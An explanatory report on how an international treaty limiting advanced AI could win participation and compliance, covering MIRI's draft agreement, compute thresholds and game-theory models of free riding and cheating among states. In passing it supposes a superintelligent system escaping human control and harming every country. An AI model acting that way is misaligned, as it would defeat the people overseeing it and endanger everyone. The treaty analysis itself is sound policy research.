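# How an International Treaty on Dangerous AI Could Secure Broad Participation and Compliance

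## What would an AI treaty ban and oversee, and who would have to take part?

An AI treaty would bind states to rules on which AI systems they and the companies on their territory may build and run. Governments have made binding agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on the gases that destroy the ozone layer, but none that limits the development of advanced AI. Most proposals for one come from people who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that such a system would do what its makers want, and a failure might be irreversible.

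One of the fullest draft treaties is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a research nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The draft has fifteen articles, each with a commentary on precedents from arms control.

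An AI treaty can include both bans and oversight. A ban forbids a kind of AI development or use outright, while oversight leaves the work legal but subjects it to reporting, licensing, monitoring or inspection. A treaty that combines them would typically prohibit training above a set threshold and require oversight of training in a range below it.

Public debate often confuses participation, compliance and depth. Participation means how many states have joined a treaty, and which ones. Compliance means that a state that has joined does what the treaty requires. Neither shows that the treaty changed anything. A country with no large data centres, for example, would comply with a ban on large training runs from the day it joined, without doing anything differently. Depth is how far a treaty moves states from what they would have done without it. A ban on training the most advanced models would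 be very deep for the United States and China and shallow for most other countries.

### How a state becomes bound

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Governments sign the text once negotiators have settled it, but for most important treaties a signature only announces the intention to join. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the main written statement of the rules, a state that has signed must in the meantime refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state agrees to be bound by ratifying the treaty, which means completing whatever its constitution requires (in the United States, ordinarily the approval of two thirds of the Senate) and then formally confirming its consent to the other states. A state that never signed can accede later, with the same effect. The obligations begin only when the treaty enters into force, usually after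 a stated number of ratifications. A state that has agreed to be bound is called a party, and any other state is a non-party.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier draft, lets any state sign and takes effect 60 days after the second signatory ratifies it. Any two countries could therefore bring it into force between themselves. If only Iceland and Uruguay ratified it, for example, it would have no effect on AI. Several deadlines in Scher and colleagues' draft run from entry into force, but no article specifies how many states, or which ones, must ratify first.

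The consent rule also means that a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not agreed to it. A treaty rule can still come to bind states generally by becoming customary law, but custom forms slowly. The UN Security Council can issue decisions that bind every UN member, but China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto them. The consent rule is a serious problem for an AI treaty because one holdout with enough computing power could do what every other state had given up. The parties can court that holdout, refuse to trade with it or threaten it, but they cannot make the ban legally binding on it by outvoting it.

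### The MIRI draft

Article I of the draft commits each party not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. This promise would be nearly impossible to apply on its own because, as Scher and colleagues write, no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They would rather limit systems by what they can do, but instead they limit compute, the computing power used in training, which they count in FLOP (floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps a chip performs). Under a legal presumption, any unauthorised development that breaks the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

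The draft and the 2023 compute cap share a ceiling but treat what lies on either side of it differently.

| Compute used in one training run | Scher and colleagues | Miotti |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^21 FLOP | No international control | No international control |
| 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP | No international control | National regulation and safeguards |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | National regulation and safeguards |
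| Above 10^24 FLOP | New training banned; existing models may keep running | Development, possession and use all banned |

Before a training run in the monitored band, a developer would hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would each have to approve the run in writing. The code could use only techniques on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The draft lets people keep using existing models, because the weights of many are public and no government can recall them, but it bans further training of them beyond 10^23 FLOP. The technical body could grant exemptions, even above the ceiling, for technologies such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

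Counting operations only works if the chips can be located, so every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to sit in a declared, monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit of computing capacity, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The threshold follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed in a low-precision format perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24. Somebody with a small undeclared cluster could therefore do a training run large enough to require monitoring, but a forbidden run would take impractically long. Parties would have 120 days to find and register their clusters. Private owners could keep their chips, though some would have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

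Compute limits also become less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold every year, and another that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold. The draft therefore restricts research too, which is its most contentious part. The restrictions cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across scattered small clusters, and advances in designing or making AI chips. Some of this work would continue under supervision and some would stop altogether. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it does not advance general abilities.

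All these numbers date from 2025, and even then the ceiling was further below the leading models than the draft's commentary suggests. The commentary places it slightly below the state of the art, comparing it to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained on about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. But MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement counts about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4. The leading models of December 2026 are several generations past GPT-4. Their makers rarely publish training compute, but all of them probably exceed the ceiling by well over a factor of ten. The ceiling has also become less restrictive in one respect, because better training methods get more out of the same compute. If methods have kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP now yields roughly what 3 × 10^24 yielded when the draft appeared.

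The draft treaty concentrates on training because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed the arrival of superintelligence just by being run. This second premise has held up less well than the first, since AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research. A treaty drafted today would probably have to oversee what models do as well as how developers train them, and Scher and colleagues expect overseeing what models do to be more invasive.

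Two institutions would run the agreement. The Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, would track chips, review training runs, classify research and propose changes to the thresholds. In an emergency, the Director-General could change a threshold immediately, for thirty days. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its initial members, would oversee the technical body. The council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

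Under this arrangement, amendments take effect when the council agrees on them, and they bind even the parties that reject them. Treaty amendments ordinarily don't bind those parties unless the treaty says so. By joining, France or India would consent in advance to any amendments the United States and China later agreed on, and would need both countries' permission for each medium-sized training run on its own soil. The draft leaves room to enlarge the council, and Scher and colleagues accept that states with substantial economic or military resources will join only if the terms suit their interests. Those states may care as much about who gets a council seat as about where the thresholds are set.

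### Other designs, and the case against a ban

Miotti's compute cap is stricter on existing technology but provides for less oversight. It has no exception for models already in use, so if it took effect today it would shut down nearly every leading AI service. It creates no inspectorate. Parties would report their own large concentrations of hardware, review the limits at a yearly conference in Geneva, and negotiate in good faith towards an agency that could later verify compliance. The cap does not restrict research into better methods, and relies on the parties to lower the thresholds as methods improve.

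Other proposals would ban nothing and allow even the most capable systems to be built under supervision. Governments could license AI developers and require safety tests, while an international body judged whether each country's regulation met an agreed standard. Alternatively, states could pool advanced development in one joint international project so that nobody had to race.

Scher and colleagues concede many of the objections to a ban. Their agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. Some critics object more to the powers it would give governments, which would track chips and monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse for liberty, because an aligned superintelligence could give between one and ten people unrivalled power. Their reply assumes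 that somebody manages to control a superintelligence, which they treat as unlikely in the rest of their argument. It will persuade readers who fear both concentrated power and loss of control more than readers who fear only one of them.

The deepest disagreement is over how dangerous AI is and whether the dangers can be foreseen. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Concern is common among researchers, but far from universal. Someone who thinks that tests will reveal dangerous abilities in time, or that defences can keep pace with attacks, has good reason to prefer oversight, which keeps the benefits of AI and can be tightened later. The case for a ban is strongest if warning signs may come too late and the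 harm cannot be undone. No existing treaty can settle that question. It also affects participation, because a government that doubts the danger will mostly see what it would have to give up under a ban.

### The states that matter most

The participation of the United States and China matters most because most of the leading developers work there, and an agreement without either of them would fail at once. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause that bound only those two countries would gain time until a developer elsewhere caught up, probably a couple of years later.

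Next come the places that make the hardware, where a few firms hold positions that nobody can quickly copy:

- Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI chips.
- TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them.
- ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print those processors.
- Two or three companies, chiefly in South Korea, dominate the specialised memory that AI chips need.

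If all these suppliers were inside a treaty, the parties could follow almost every new chip from factory to data centre. Any supplier left outside might sell to non-parties. China is building its own supply chain, which has weakened the other suppliers' control over chips. Taiwan could hardly join a treaty in the ordinary way, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear practice for a solution. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors through an arrangement with the United States.

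Countries that host large data centres matter because governments enforce a treaty on their own territory. When an American company trains a model in the Gulf or South-East Asia, the host government must let inspectors in or send the police. Most large AI data centres are in the United States and China, but the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, among others, have tried to attract them.

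A low ceiling makes this group much larger. On the same assumptions as before, a thousand H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days, and at 2025 prices they cost around $30 million. Nearly any government, and many companies, could afford that. The resulting model would be far weaker than the best ones, but training it would still violate the draft. The treaty would therefore need dozens of states that will never compete at the frontier to at least cooperate in tracking chips.

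### What exists in December 2026

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the nearest thing to a general AI treaty. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. Its convention requires parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit how powerful a system may be.

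The convention is not yet in force, though some accounts say it is. According to the Wikipedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, it takes effect at least three months after it receives five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members. The Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China. It records one ratification, by the European Union, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. Since the Union is not a Council of Europe member, three member countries must still ratify it.

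In a declaration attached to its ratification, the Union stated that it would apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act, adopted in 2024. On that point, at least, it can comply largely by doing what it had already decided to do. Norway likewise undertook to apply the convention's principles to private actors, while Ukraine promised only "other appropriate measures". The convention allows these choices, which makes joining easier but leaves the parties with unequal duties.

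The UN General Assembly decided in August 2025 to set up a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with sessions in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue gives governments a place to talk, but neither can impose obligations.

The countries that matter most have joined voluntary pacts on AI, but these pacts require little, and a government or company can abandon its promises without breaking a treaty. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to cooperate on safety. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. The United States and China also agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear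 weapons, and they have since talked about AI more broadly.

On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers, gave a group of government experts two years to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that most of the participating governments considered existing law insufficient, and that campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the convention's parties decide by consensus, and the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover such weapons. The conference put off deciding whether the instrument will be legally binding.

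The Swiss diplomat who chaired the meeting called the outcome a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had pressed for binding rules, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate them (ICRC (2026)). The experts have until the end of 2028 to produce a text, and any of the 128 parties can then block its adoption as a binding protocol.

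## Why might a state stay out or cheat?

A government can believe that advanced AI endangers everyone and still prefer to leave the restrictions to others. If enough other governments restrict their AI development, it shares in the safety while keeping its own research and industry. Economists call this free riding. Within a country, the authorities can tax or fine people who do not contribute, but nobody can do the same to states, because a treaty binds only those that consent to it.

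The economist Scott Barrett developed much of the theory of how treaties cope with free riding, mostly with pollution in mind. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce an environmental treaty. Such an agreement lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it and no outsider prefers to join. Membership stops changing at the size where both conditions hold.

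### Ten states and a costly ban

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives the simplest version of the theory. Suppose ten equal states each decide whether to comply with a ban. Each state that complies gives up 10 units of benefit but provides 3 units to every state, including itself. If all ten comply, each receives 30 and gives up 10, for a net gain of 20. If none comply, each gains 0.

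A state deciding alone will not comply, whatever the others do, because it would give up 10 to gain only 3. The remaining 27 of the benefit would go to other states. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by refusing to cooperate, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated.

A treaty changes the calculation because its members decide together. Barrett assumes that they choose what is best for the group and then keep their word. With three members, each would gain 9 from the ban but give up 10, so they would not adopt it. With four, each would gain 12, for a net gain of 2. None of the four would leave, because the other three would then drop the ban and the leaver's net gain would fall from 2 to 0.

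If a fifth state joins, each member receives 15 and keeps 5, so the original four are better off. The fifth state is worse off, because outside the treaty it received 12 from the others' restraint and gave up nothing. It would therefore leave, and the other four would keep the ban because they are still better off with it than without it. A sixth or seventh member would also give up 10 to gain 3.

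The treaty therefore stops at four members, which gain 2 each, while the six outsiders gain 12 each. Together the ten states gain 80, when they could have gained 200. Every state wants the treaty to exist but would rather be outside it. If all ten choose at once, the example doesn't determine which four join. Barrett shows that if they choose in turn, the first six refuse and the last four have to join, so a state does better by refusing early.

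In general, the stable group's size is the smallest whole number greater than the cost divided by the benefit, which is 10/3 here. In the table, the cost stays at 10 and the benefit varies.

| Benefit that each complying state gives every state | Size of the stable group | Total gain with that group | Total gain if all ten complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 35 | 50 |
| 3 | 4 | 80 | 200 |
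| 6 | 2 | 100 | 500 |

Fewer states join a ban when the benefits of cooperation are larger. In a group of ten states, two or three will find the ban worthwhile on their own if the benefit is large, and the rest can stay out and rely on them to keep it. All ten join only when joint action is barely worthwhile.

Three decades of later work have qualified this result but not overturned it. According to the review in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026), models with identical countries typically produce agreements of two to four members unless something else holds them together. Larger groups can form when countries differ, but one study in the review found that these groups need members who contribute little to the common good. An AI treaty could easily grow the same way, by signing up dozens of countries that have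 no large data centres.

Whether a state stays in a treaty depends largely on what it expects to happen if it leaves. Only small groups form when a state expects the others to carry on without it. If it expects the whole agreement to collapse, Grabisch and colleagues note, even a treaty of all countries can hold. This helps keep the United States and China in an AI treaty, because neither could leave and expect the other to keep the ban, so neither can free ride on the other. Barrett finds that two states in a prisoner's dilemma can always sustain full cooperation. A middling state with a few thousand chips might still free ride, because the treaty would probably survive without it.

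Barrett (1999) argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that free riding can persist even when every country joins a treaty, which would reconcile the theory with the nearly universal membership of many real treaties. Governments that negotiate by consensus may agree on so little that no country gains by leaving, and each then contributes less than would be best for all. For example, 190 countries might all join a treaty to report their largest training runs because it would require little of them.

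### Why the threat to stop cooperating is weak

Because states deal with one another for decades, they might deter cheating by threatening to end future cooperation. In theory, this works for any number of patient states. They all announce that they will permanently abandon the ban if anyone cheats, and the threat deters each of them from cheating.

Barrett objects that governments can renegotiate. Once a state has cheated, all ten states would do better by starting again than by carrying out the threat. A milder punishment has the same problem. Suppose one state cheats for a year and then returns to compliance, and the other nine must punish it by suspending their own restraint for a year. During that year each of the nine would receive only 3, from the returning state's compliance, whereas each would receive 20 if they forgave it at once. They would therefore forgive it, and a state considering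 cheating can predict this.

In a world of only four such states, the other three would each get 3 from punishing and 2 from forgiving, so they would punish. With five states, the other four would each get 3 from punishing and 5 from forgiving, so the threat to punish is not credible, and the limit is again four states.

The threat has a further drawback for an AI ban, because states that answered a breach by resuming forbidden training would add to the danger the treaty was meant to remove. They might do it anyway for fear of falling behind, so the threat may be more believable than in the pollution case, but carrying it out would do much more damage.

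### Penalties and the tipping point

Members can also penalize states that stay out. Suppose there are still ten states and the benefit is still 3, but every member now imposes a penalty of 1, such as a tariff, on each outsider. An outsider then loses 4 if there are four members and 9 if there are nine. This assumes for now that the penalties do not hurt the members and that outsiders do not retaliate.

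| Members already in | Payoff outside, no penalties | Payoff outside, with penalties | Payoff from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| 6 | 18 | 12 | 11 |
| 7 | 21 | 14 | 14 |
| 8 | 24 | 16 | 17 |
| 9 | 27 | 18 | 20 |

With three members, the ban is not worth keeping, so there is nothing to free ride on. With four or more members and no penalties, a state's payoff is always 7 higher if it stays out than if it joins. With penalties, that advantage shrinks as the treaty grows and disappears at seven members. Beyond seven members, a state does better by joining, and each new member makes joining more attractive to those still outside.

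Membership can now settle at either four or ten states. If four states start the treaty, it stays at four, because staying out is worth 8 to a fifth state and joining only 5. If eight states join, the last two follow. Game theorists call this a coordination game because each state wants to do what enough of the others are doing. The difficulty is getting all of them to the better outcome together.

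A minimum participation clause, which delays a treaty until a stated number of states has joined, can help bring about full participation. Suppose ten states could join and the clause requires eight. A state that ratifies early risks nothing, because it has no duties until seven others have ratified. When the eighth ratifies, the ban and the penalties on outsiders begin together, and the remaining two states are better off joining. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, found that a credible threat of trade sanctions, combined with such a clause, may bring full cooperation without anyone restricting trade, since no outsiders remain to penalise.

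The clause would not achieve this by itself. Suppose a treaty without penalties takes effect only if all ten states join, and nine have joined. The nine would get 17 each if they waived the clause and went ahead, and nothing if they kept to it, so the tenth state can expect them to waive it. Even with penalties, five or six early members might be tempted to start without the rest, because the ban would immediately bring them 5 or 8 each, respectively. That would leave the treaty small, so the clause has to be hard to waive.

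Retaliation makes the scheme riskier. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, argue that a promise by outsiders not to retaliate would not be credible. If each outsider in the example also imposes a penalty of 1 on each member, the tipping point rises from seven to eight. If a group of four penalised the six others, each member would lose 6 to retaliation and end with −4, which is worse than having no treaty. Governments therefore have good reason to wait for a large group before they threaten anyone.

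### Cheating from inside

A state that dislikes a ban can also join and then break it. Barrett considers this the smaller problem, because a state can gain no more by cheating than by withdrawing entirely. A punishment severe enough to keep states from withdrawing will therefore also keep them from cheating.

This conclusion depends on states being able to see what the others do, but a training run can be kept secret. With all ten states in the treaty and penalties in force, a state that left openly would drop from 20 to 18. A member that cheated undetected would get the outsider's 27 without the penalties. The penalties therefore remove the incentive to leave but not the incentive to cheat in secret. Free riding by outsiders is the main obstacle to a treaty on carbon emissions, which are hard to hide on a national scale. In an AI treaty, secret cheating by members could matter just as much.

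### When one violator can undo everyone's safety

In the ten-state example, each complying state adds 3 for everyone, whatever the others do. Cuts in carbon emissions work roughly like this. A ban on superintelligence may not, because a single system that escapes control could harm every country, including those that kept the ban. In an essay on countries outside its proposed agreement, MIRI argues that one incautious project in such a country could cancel out the sacrifices of all the parties.

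Suppose each of the ten states still loses 10 by complying, but gains 30 if all ten comply and nothing otherwise. If all comply, each ends up with 20. A state that broke the ban would save its 10 but lose the 30 and end up with nothing. It could not free ride on the other nine, because their restraint would no longer benefit it. But a state that expects even one other to break the ban will not comply either, because it would lose 10 and gain nothing. The stable outcomes are that everyone complies or that nobody does.

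Real conditions lie between the two versions. Most countries could not build superintelligence soon even if they tried, so their restraint is not essential in the way the all-or-nothing version assumes. Partial restraint also delays the development of superintelligence. MIRI holds that a coalition controlling the supply of chips could slow outsiders and detect their projects, so an incomplete treaty would still be worth having. The all-or-nothing version applies best to the few states that could reach the frontier on their own.

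This reasoning also applies only if the danger reaches the builder. A government that expects a superintelligence to kill its own citizens has little reason to build one in secret, however much it distrusts its rivals. Suppose instead that its leaders are confident they can control the system and value the advantage at 25. They would cheat, because the treaty offers only 20. With the same technology and treaty text, a government could be in a coordination game or a race, depending on what it believes about the danger.

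A single capable state that doubts the danger of superintelligence could change the outcome for everyone. Governments that fear superintelligence would see that their own restraint no longer protected them, and they might try to stop that state. MIRI concedes that if they had their own chips and doubted they could stop it, they might abandon the agreement and join the race.

In a close parallel from climate research, Barrett (2013) examined whether fear of a catastrophic threshold could sustain a treaty. The paper, *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, begins with an experiment by other researchers. Players in groups of six each received €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common pot in each of ten rounds, without talking to one another. If the pot reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, each had a 90% chance of losing everything. Only five of the ten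 groups reached the target.

Barrett argues that a treaty would have solved the players' problem. In a simplified version of the game, the treaty requires each of the six players to contribute €20, which leaves them €20 each. If one withdraws, the other five contribute €84 between them, just enough to make it worthwhile for the one who withdrew to supply the missing €36. That player would be left with €4 instead of €20, so nobody withdraws. Fear of catastrophe is enough to enforce the treaty when everyone knows where the threshold lies and the loss from crossing it is large compared with the cost of avoiding it.

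The effect normally disappears when nobody knows where the threshold lies. Each country then sees its own contribution as slightly lowering the odds of disaster for everyone, so it is again tempted to leave the effort to others. In Barrett's model, uncertainty about the threshold matters much more than uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be.

AI is closer to this harder case, because even researchers who expect disaster from superintelligence cannot name the training run that would cause it. A government can tell itself that a slightly larger model will almost certainly be safe, and it may be right several times in a row. A treaty can set its own limit, such as the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues. This makes violations easier to define, but slightly exceeding the limit would not cause a catastrophe, so the parties have to deter violations themselves.

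### A payoff model for an AI treaty

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) assign numerical payoffs to the choice between a treaty and a race. The guarantees are a proposed device on each AI chip that could prove what the chip had computed or block forbidden work. The payoff model depends only on how quickly the parties would discover a breach, not on the device itself.

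Two rival states or blocs have an agreement, and each can keep it or secretly break it. Once one side detects a breach, it abandons the agreement too, and an open race follows. Aarne and Petrie use four quantities:

- U(C) is the value to a state of the agreement holding, with the present balance of power intact and the major risks avoided. They set it at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. A U(W) of 2 means that a state values victory twice as highly as the agreement.
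- P(doom) is the probability that a race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or loss of control over AI.
- P(W | D) is the probability that the first side to defect wins the race, provided that no catastrophe occurs.

Both losing the race and suffering a catastrophe count as 0. A state therefore does better by keeping the agreement as long as

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1.

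Aarne and Petrie assume a value of 1.5 for winning and a 10% risk of catastrophe. Multiplying 1.5 by the 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe gives 1.35, so a state should stay in unless breaking the agreement gives it more than about a 74% chance of winning. They think verification could plausibly expose a breach quickly enough to make such a large advantage very unlikely.

If the probability of doom, P(doom), is high enough, a state would stay in the treaty even if cheating made victory certain. Aarne and Petrie give the cut-off as 1/U(W), where U(W) is the value of winning, but this is a slip. Their own condition gives 1 − 1/U(W). If winning is worth 1.5, the cut-off is 33% rather than 67%.

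The decision to join works the same way, except that one side may already be ahead, and a state's chance of winning without a treaty replaces P(W | D). Aarne and Petrie conclude that even a state with an 80% chance of winning may prefer the treaty, given plausible values for the other quantities. With the values in their own example, however, that state would prefer to race, because racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than the treaty's 1. It would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, or valued winning at less than about 1.39. The weaker side could also offer concessions that made the treaty worth at least 8% more to the leader.

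So the finding holds, but only narrowly, and it is very sensitive to how much a government wants to win. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that U(W) would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount. They chose 1.5 as a compromise between that and near-indifference to further gains. The table applies their condition to other values of U(W).

| Value of winning, U(W) | Chance of winning above which a state would cheat, if P(doom) is 10% | P(doom) above which a state with an 80% chance of winning would join |
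|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 93% | Joins at any risk |
| 1.5 | 74% | 17% |
| 2 | 56% | 38% |
| 5 | 22% | 75% |

At a value of 5, even a state with poor odds would gamble, and whether a treaty can hold then depends almost entirely on whether leaders think catastrophe is more likely than not.

The 10% risk is a rough figure too. Aarne and Petrie start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise the figure to 10% because an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous than the future in general and could also cause a war. The adjustment is reasonable, but governments will act on their own estimates. A leader who puts the risk at zero and the value of winning at 1.5 would cheat if doing so gave a 67% chance of victory, and one with an 80% chance would never join.

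Some of the other assumptions make the treaty look stronger than it is, most importantly the assumption that defeat is as bad as catastrophe. Most governments would presumably rather come second to a human rival than see humanity destroyed, as Aarne and Petrie accept. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the chance of winning above which a state does better by cheating falls from 74% to 61%, and the state with an 80% chance will join only if it sees a risk of at least 23%. But Goldstein and Salib, writing in Lawfare, report that the participants in the race regard the stakes as existential, because second place could mean annihilation in a later war. Some leaders may therefore value losing at zero, whether or not they are right.

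A state with a large lead might also use some of that lead to develop AI more slowly and safely, which would lower P(doom) for the state most tempted to race. Aarne and Petrie mention this possibility but think it matters little in the cases that interest them most. It would matter more for a state that was confident of staying well ahead.

The condition also assumes that the other side is certain to keep the agreement, which will rarely be the case. Suppose that the first to cheat wins 70% of the time, and that the odds are even if both cheat at once. With the values from the example, a state that keeps the agreement can expect 1 if its rival is honest but only about 0.41 if its rival is cheating. A state that cheats can expect about 0.95 against an honest rival and 0.68 against one that is also cheating. A state therefore does better by cheating once it thinks there is more than about a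 one-in-six chance that its rival already is. This means an agreement can satisfy the stability condition and still break down through suspicion. Reliable verification helps by shortening the head start that a cheat can gain and by reassuring each side that the other is honest.

Finally, the model has only two players, and in it their agreement removes the major risks entirely. If a project in some third country left a 5% chance of catastrophe, the agreement would be worth 0.95 rather than 1, and the cut-off for cheating would fall from 74% to 70%. That drop is modest, but it would grow with each capable state that stayed outside the agreement.

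### What outsiders can do short of building superintelligence

A country does not need to build superintelligence to weaken a treaty against it. MIRI describes several lesser harms:

- Companies or governments inside the treaty could move forbidden research to an unmonitored country. The mere opportunity would feed suspicion among the parties.
- Researchers could leave for countries without restrictions. So few people can advance frontier AI that even a small number of departures could matter.
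- Firms outside the treaty would not have to pay for compliance and could undercut those inside. The firms that lost business would lobby their governments not to join.
- The parties would have to pay to monitor every non-party, including those that turned out to pose no threat.
- Outsiders could keep improving chips and training methods, so that dangerous work would need ever smaller clusters.
- A non-party could develop a model stronger than any available inside the treaty, which would make simply running AI more dangerous.

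MIRI argues these points from first principles and does not estimate their size. The effect of better methods is the easiest to estimate roughly. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in compute needs. At that rate, a state outside the treaty with a hundredth of the compute it needed would have enough in a little over four years, without acquiring any new chips. A treaty that stopped most of the world's AI research would lengthen that time considerably, and MIRI expects a state with little compute to need many years. The treaty would still have to tighten its limits as long as such research continued anywhere.

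Monitoring costs also affect participation. They are highest at the start, when many countries are still outside the treaty and few members share the bill, and they weigh most on small states with little intelligence capacity. Each new member lowers the cost for the rest, so the treaty is harder to start but becomes easier to join as it grows, much as with penalties in the ten-state example. MIRI expects large founding members, including the United States and China, to pay for much of the early monitoring.

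A treaty could even grow because competitors outside it undercut its members' firms. Barrett discusses the equivalent in environmental treaties, known as leakage, in which production moves from countries that restrict it to countries that do not. Leakage makes restraint less effective and tempts more states to stay out, but it also gives members a self-interested reason to restrict trade with outsiders. A government whose AI companies were losing customers to an unregulated competitor abroad would benefit from shutting that competitor out of its market, so outsiders would have more reason to believe its threat to do so.

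## Do treaties change what states do, and does enforcement matter?

Barrett's models predict that a treaty without credible penalties will either attract few members or require little of them. Yet governments appear to keep most of their treaty promises, even though they rarely punish one another for breaking them. Researchers have argued about why since the early 1990s. The managerial school believes that most governments mean to comply and need help when they fall short. The enforcement school replies that treaties work without punishment only because they require so little. Drafters of an AI treaty would focus on clear rules, technical help and regular talks if they followed the managerial school, but would start with penalties if they followed the enforcement school.

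### Breaches as honest failures

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) is the classic statement of the managerial view. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can measure how often states comply in general. For example, it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They therefore assume that states tend to comply, and offer three reasons for thinking so. Officials find it easier to follow an existing rule than to work out again each year whether following it benefits the state. Governments negotiate at length before joining, so they usually get terms they can accept. And most officials feel that legal obligations ought to be kept.

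Chayes and Chayes find that states seldom fall short of their treaty obligations out of wilful defiance. Often the text is unclear. For example, the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles required the United States and the Soviet Union to put early-warning radars on the edge of their territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, and it was arguable whether these met the requirement. An AI treaty would raise similar arguments about what counts as one training run, for example when a developer trains several models separately and then merges them.

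Many governments also lack the means to comply. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on gases that destroy the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of those gases. Most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without help. Rich countries have trouble too. Inspectors in Iraq found that its nuclear weapons programme had used suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where governments were presumably trying hardest to control such exports. Export controls on AI chips may fail in the same way. Finally, large changes to an industry take years, so a country on its way to compliance can look like a violator.

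These causes call for money and technical help, better ways to settle disputes about a treaty's meaning, and enough openness for states to see what the others are doing. If a government still does not comply, the other parties press it to explain itself until it runs out of excuses. The Soviet Union built another radar near Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and said that it was for tracking objects in space. After years of American complaints, it admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The United States never seriously considered leaving the treaty, but it did make progress on later arms agreements depend on the outcome, which the enforcement school would call a penalty.

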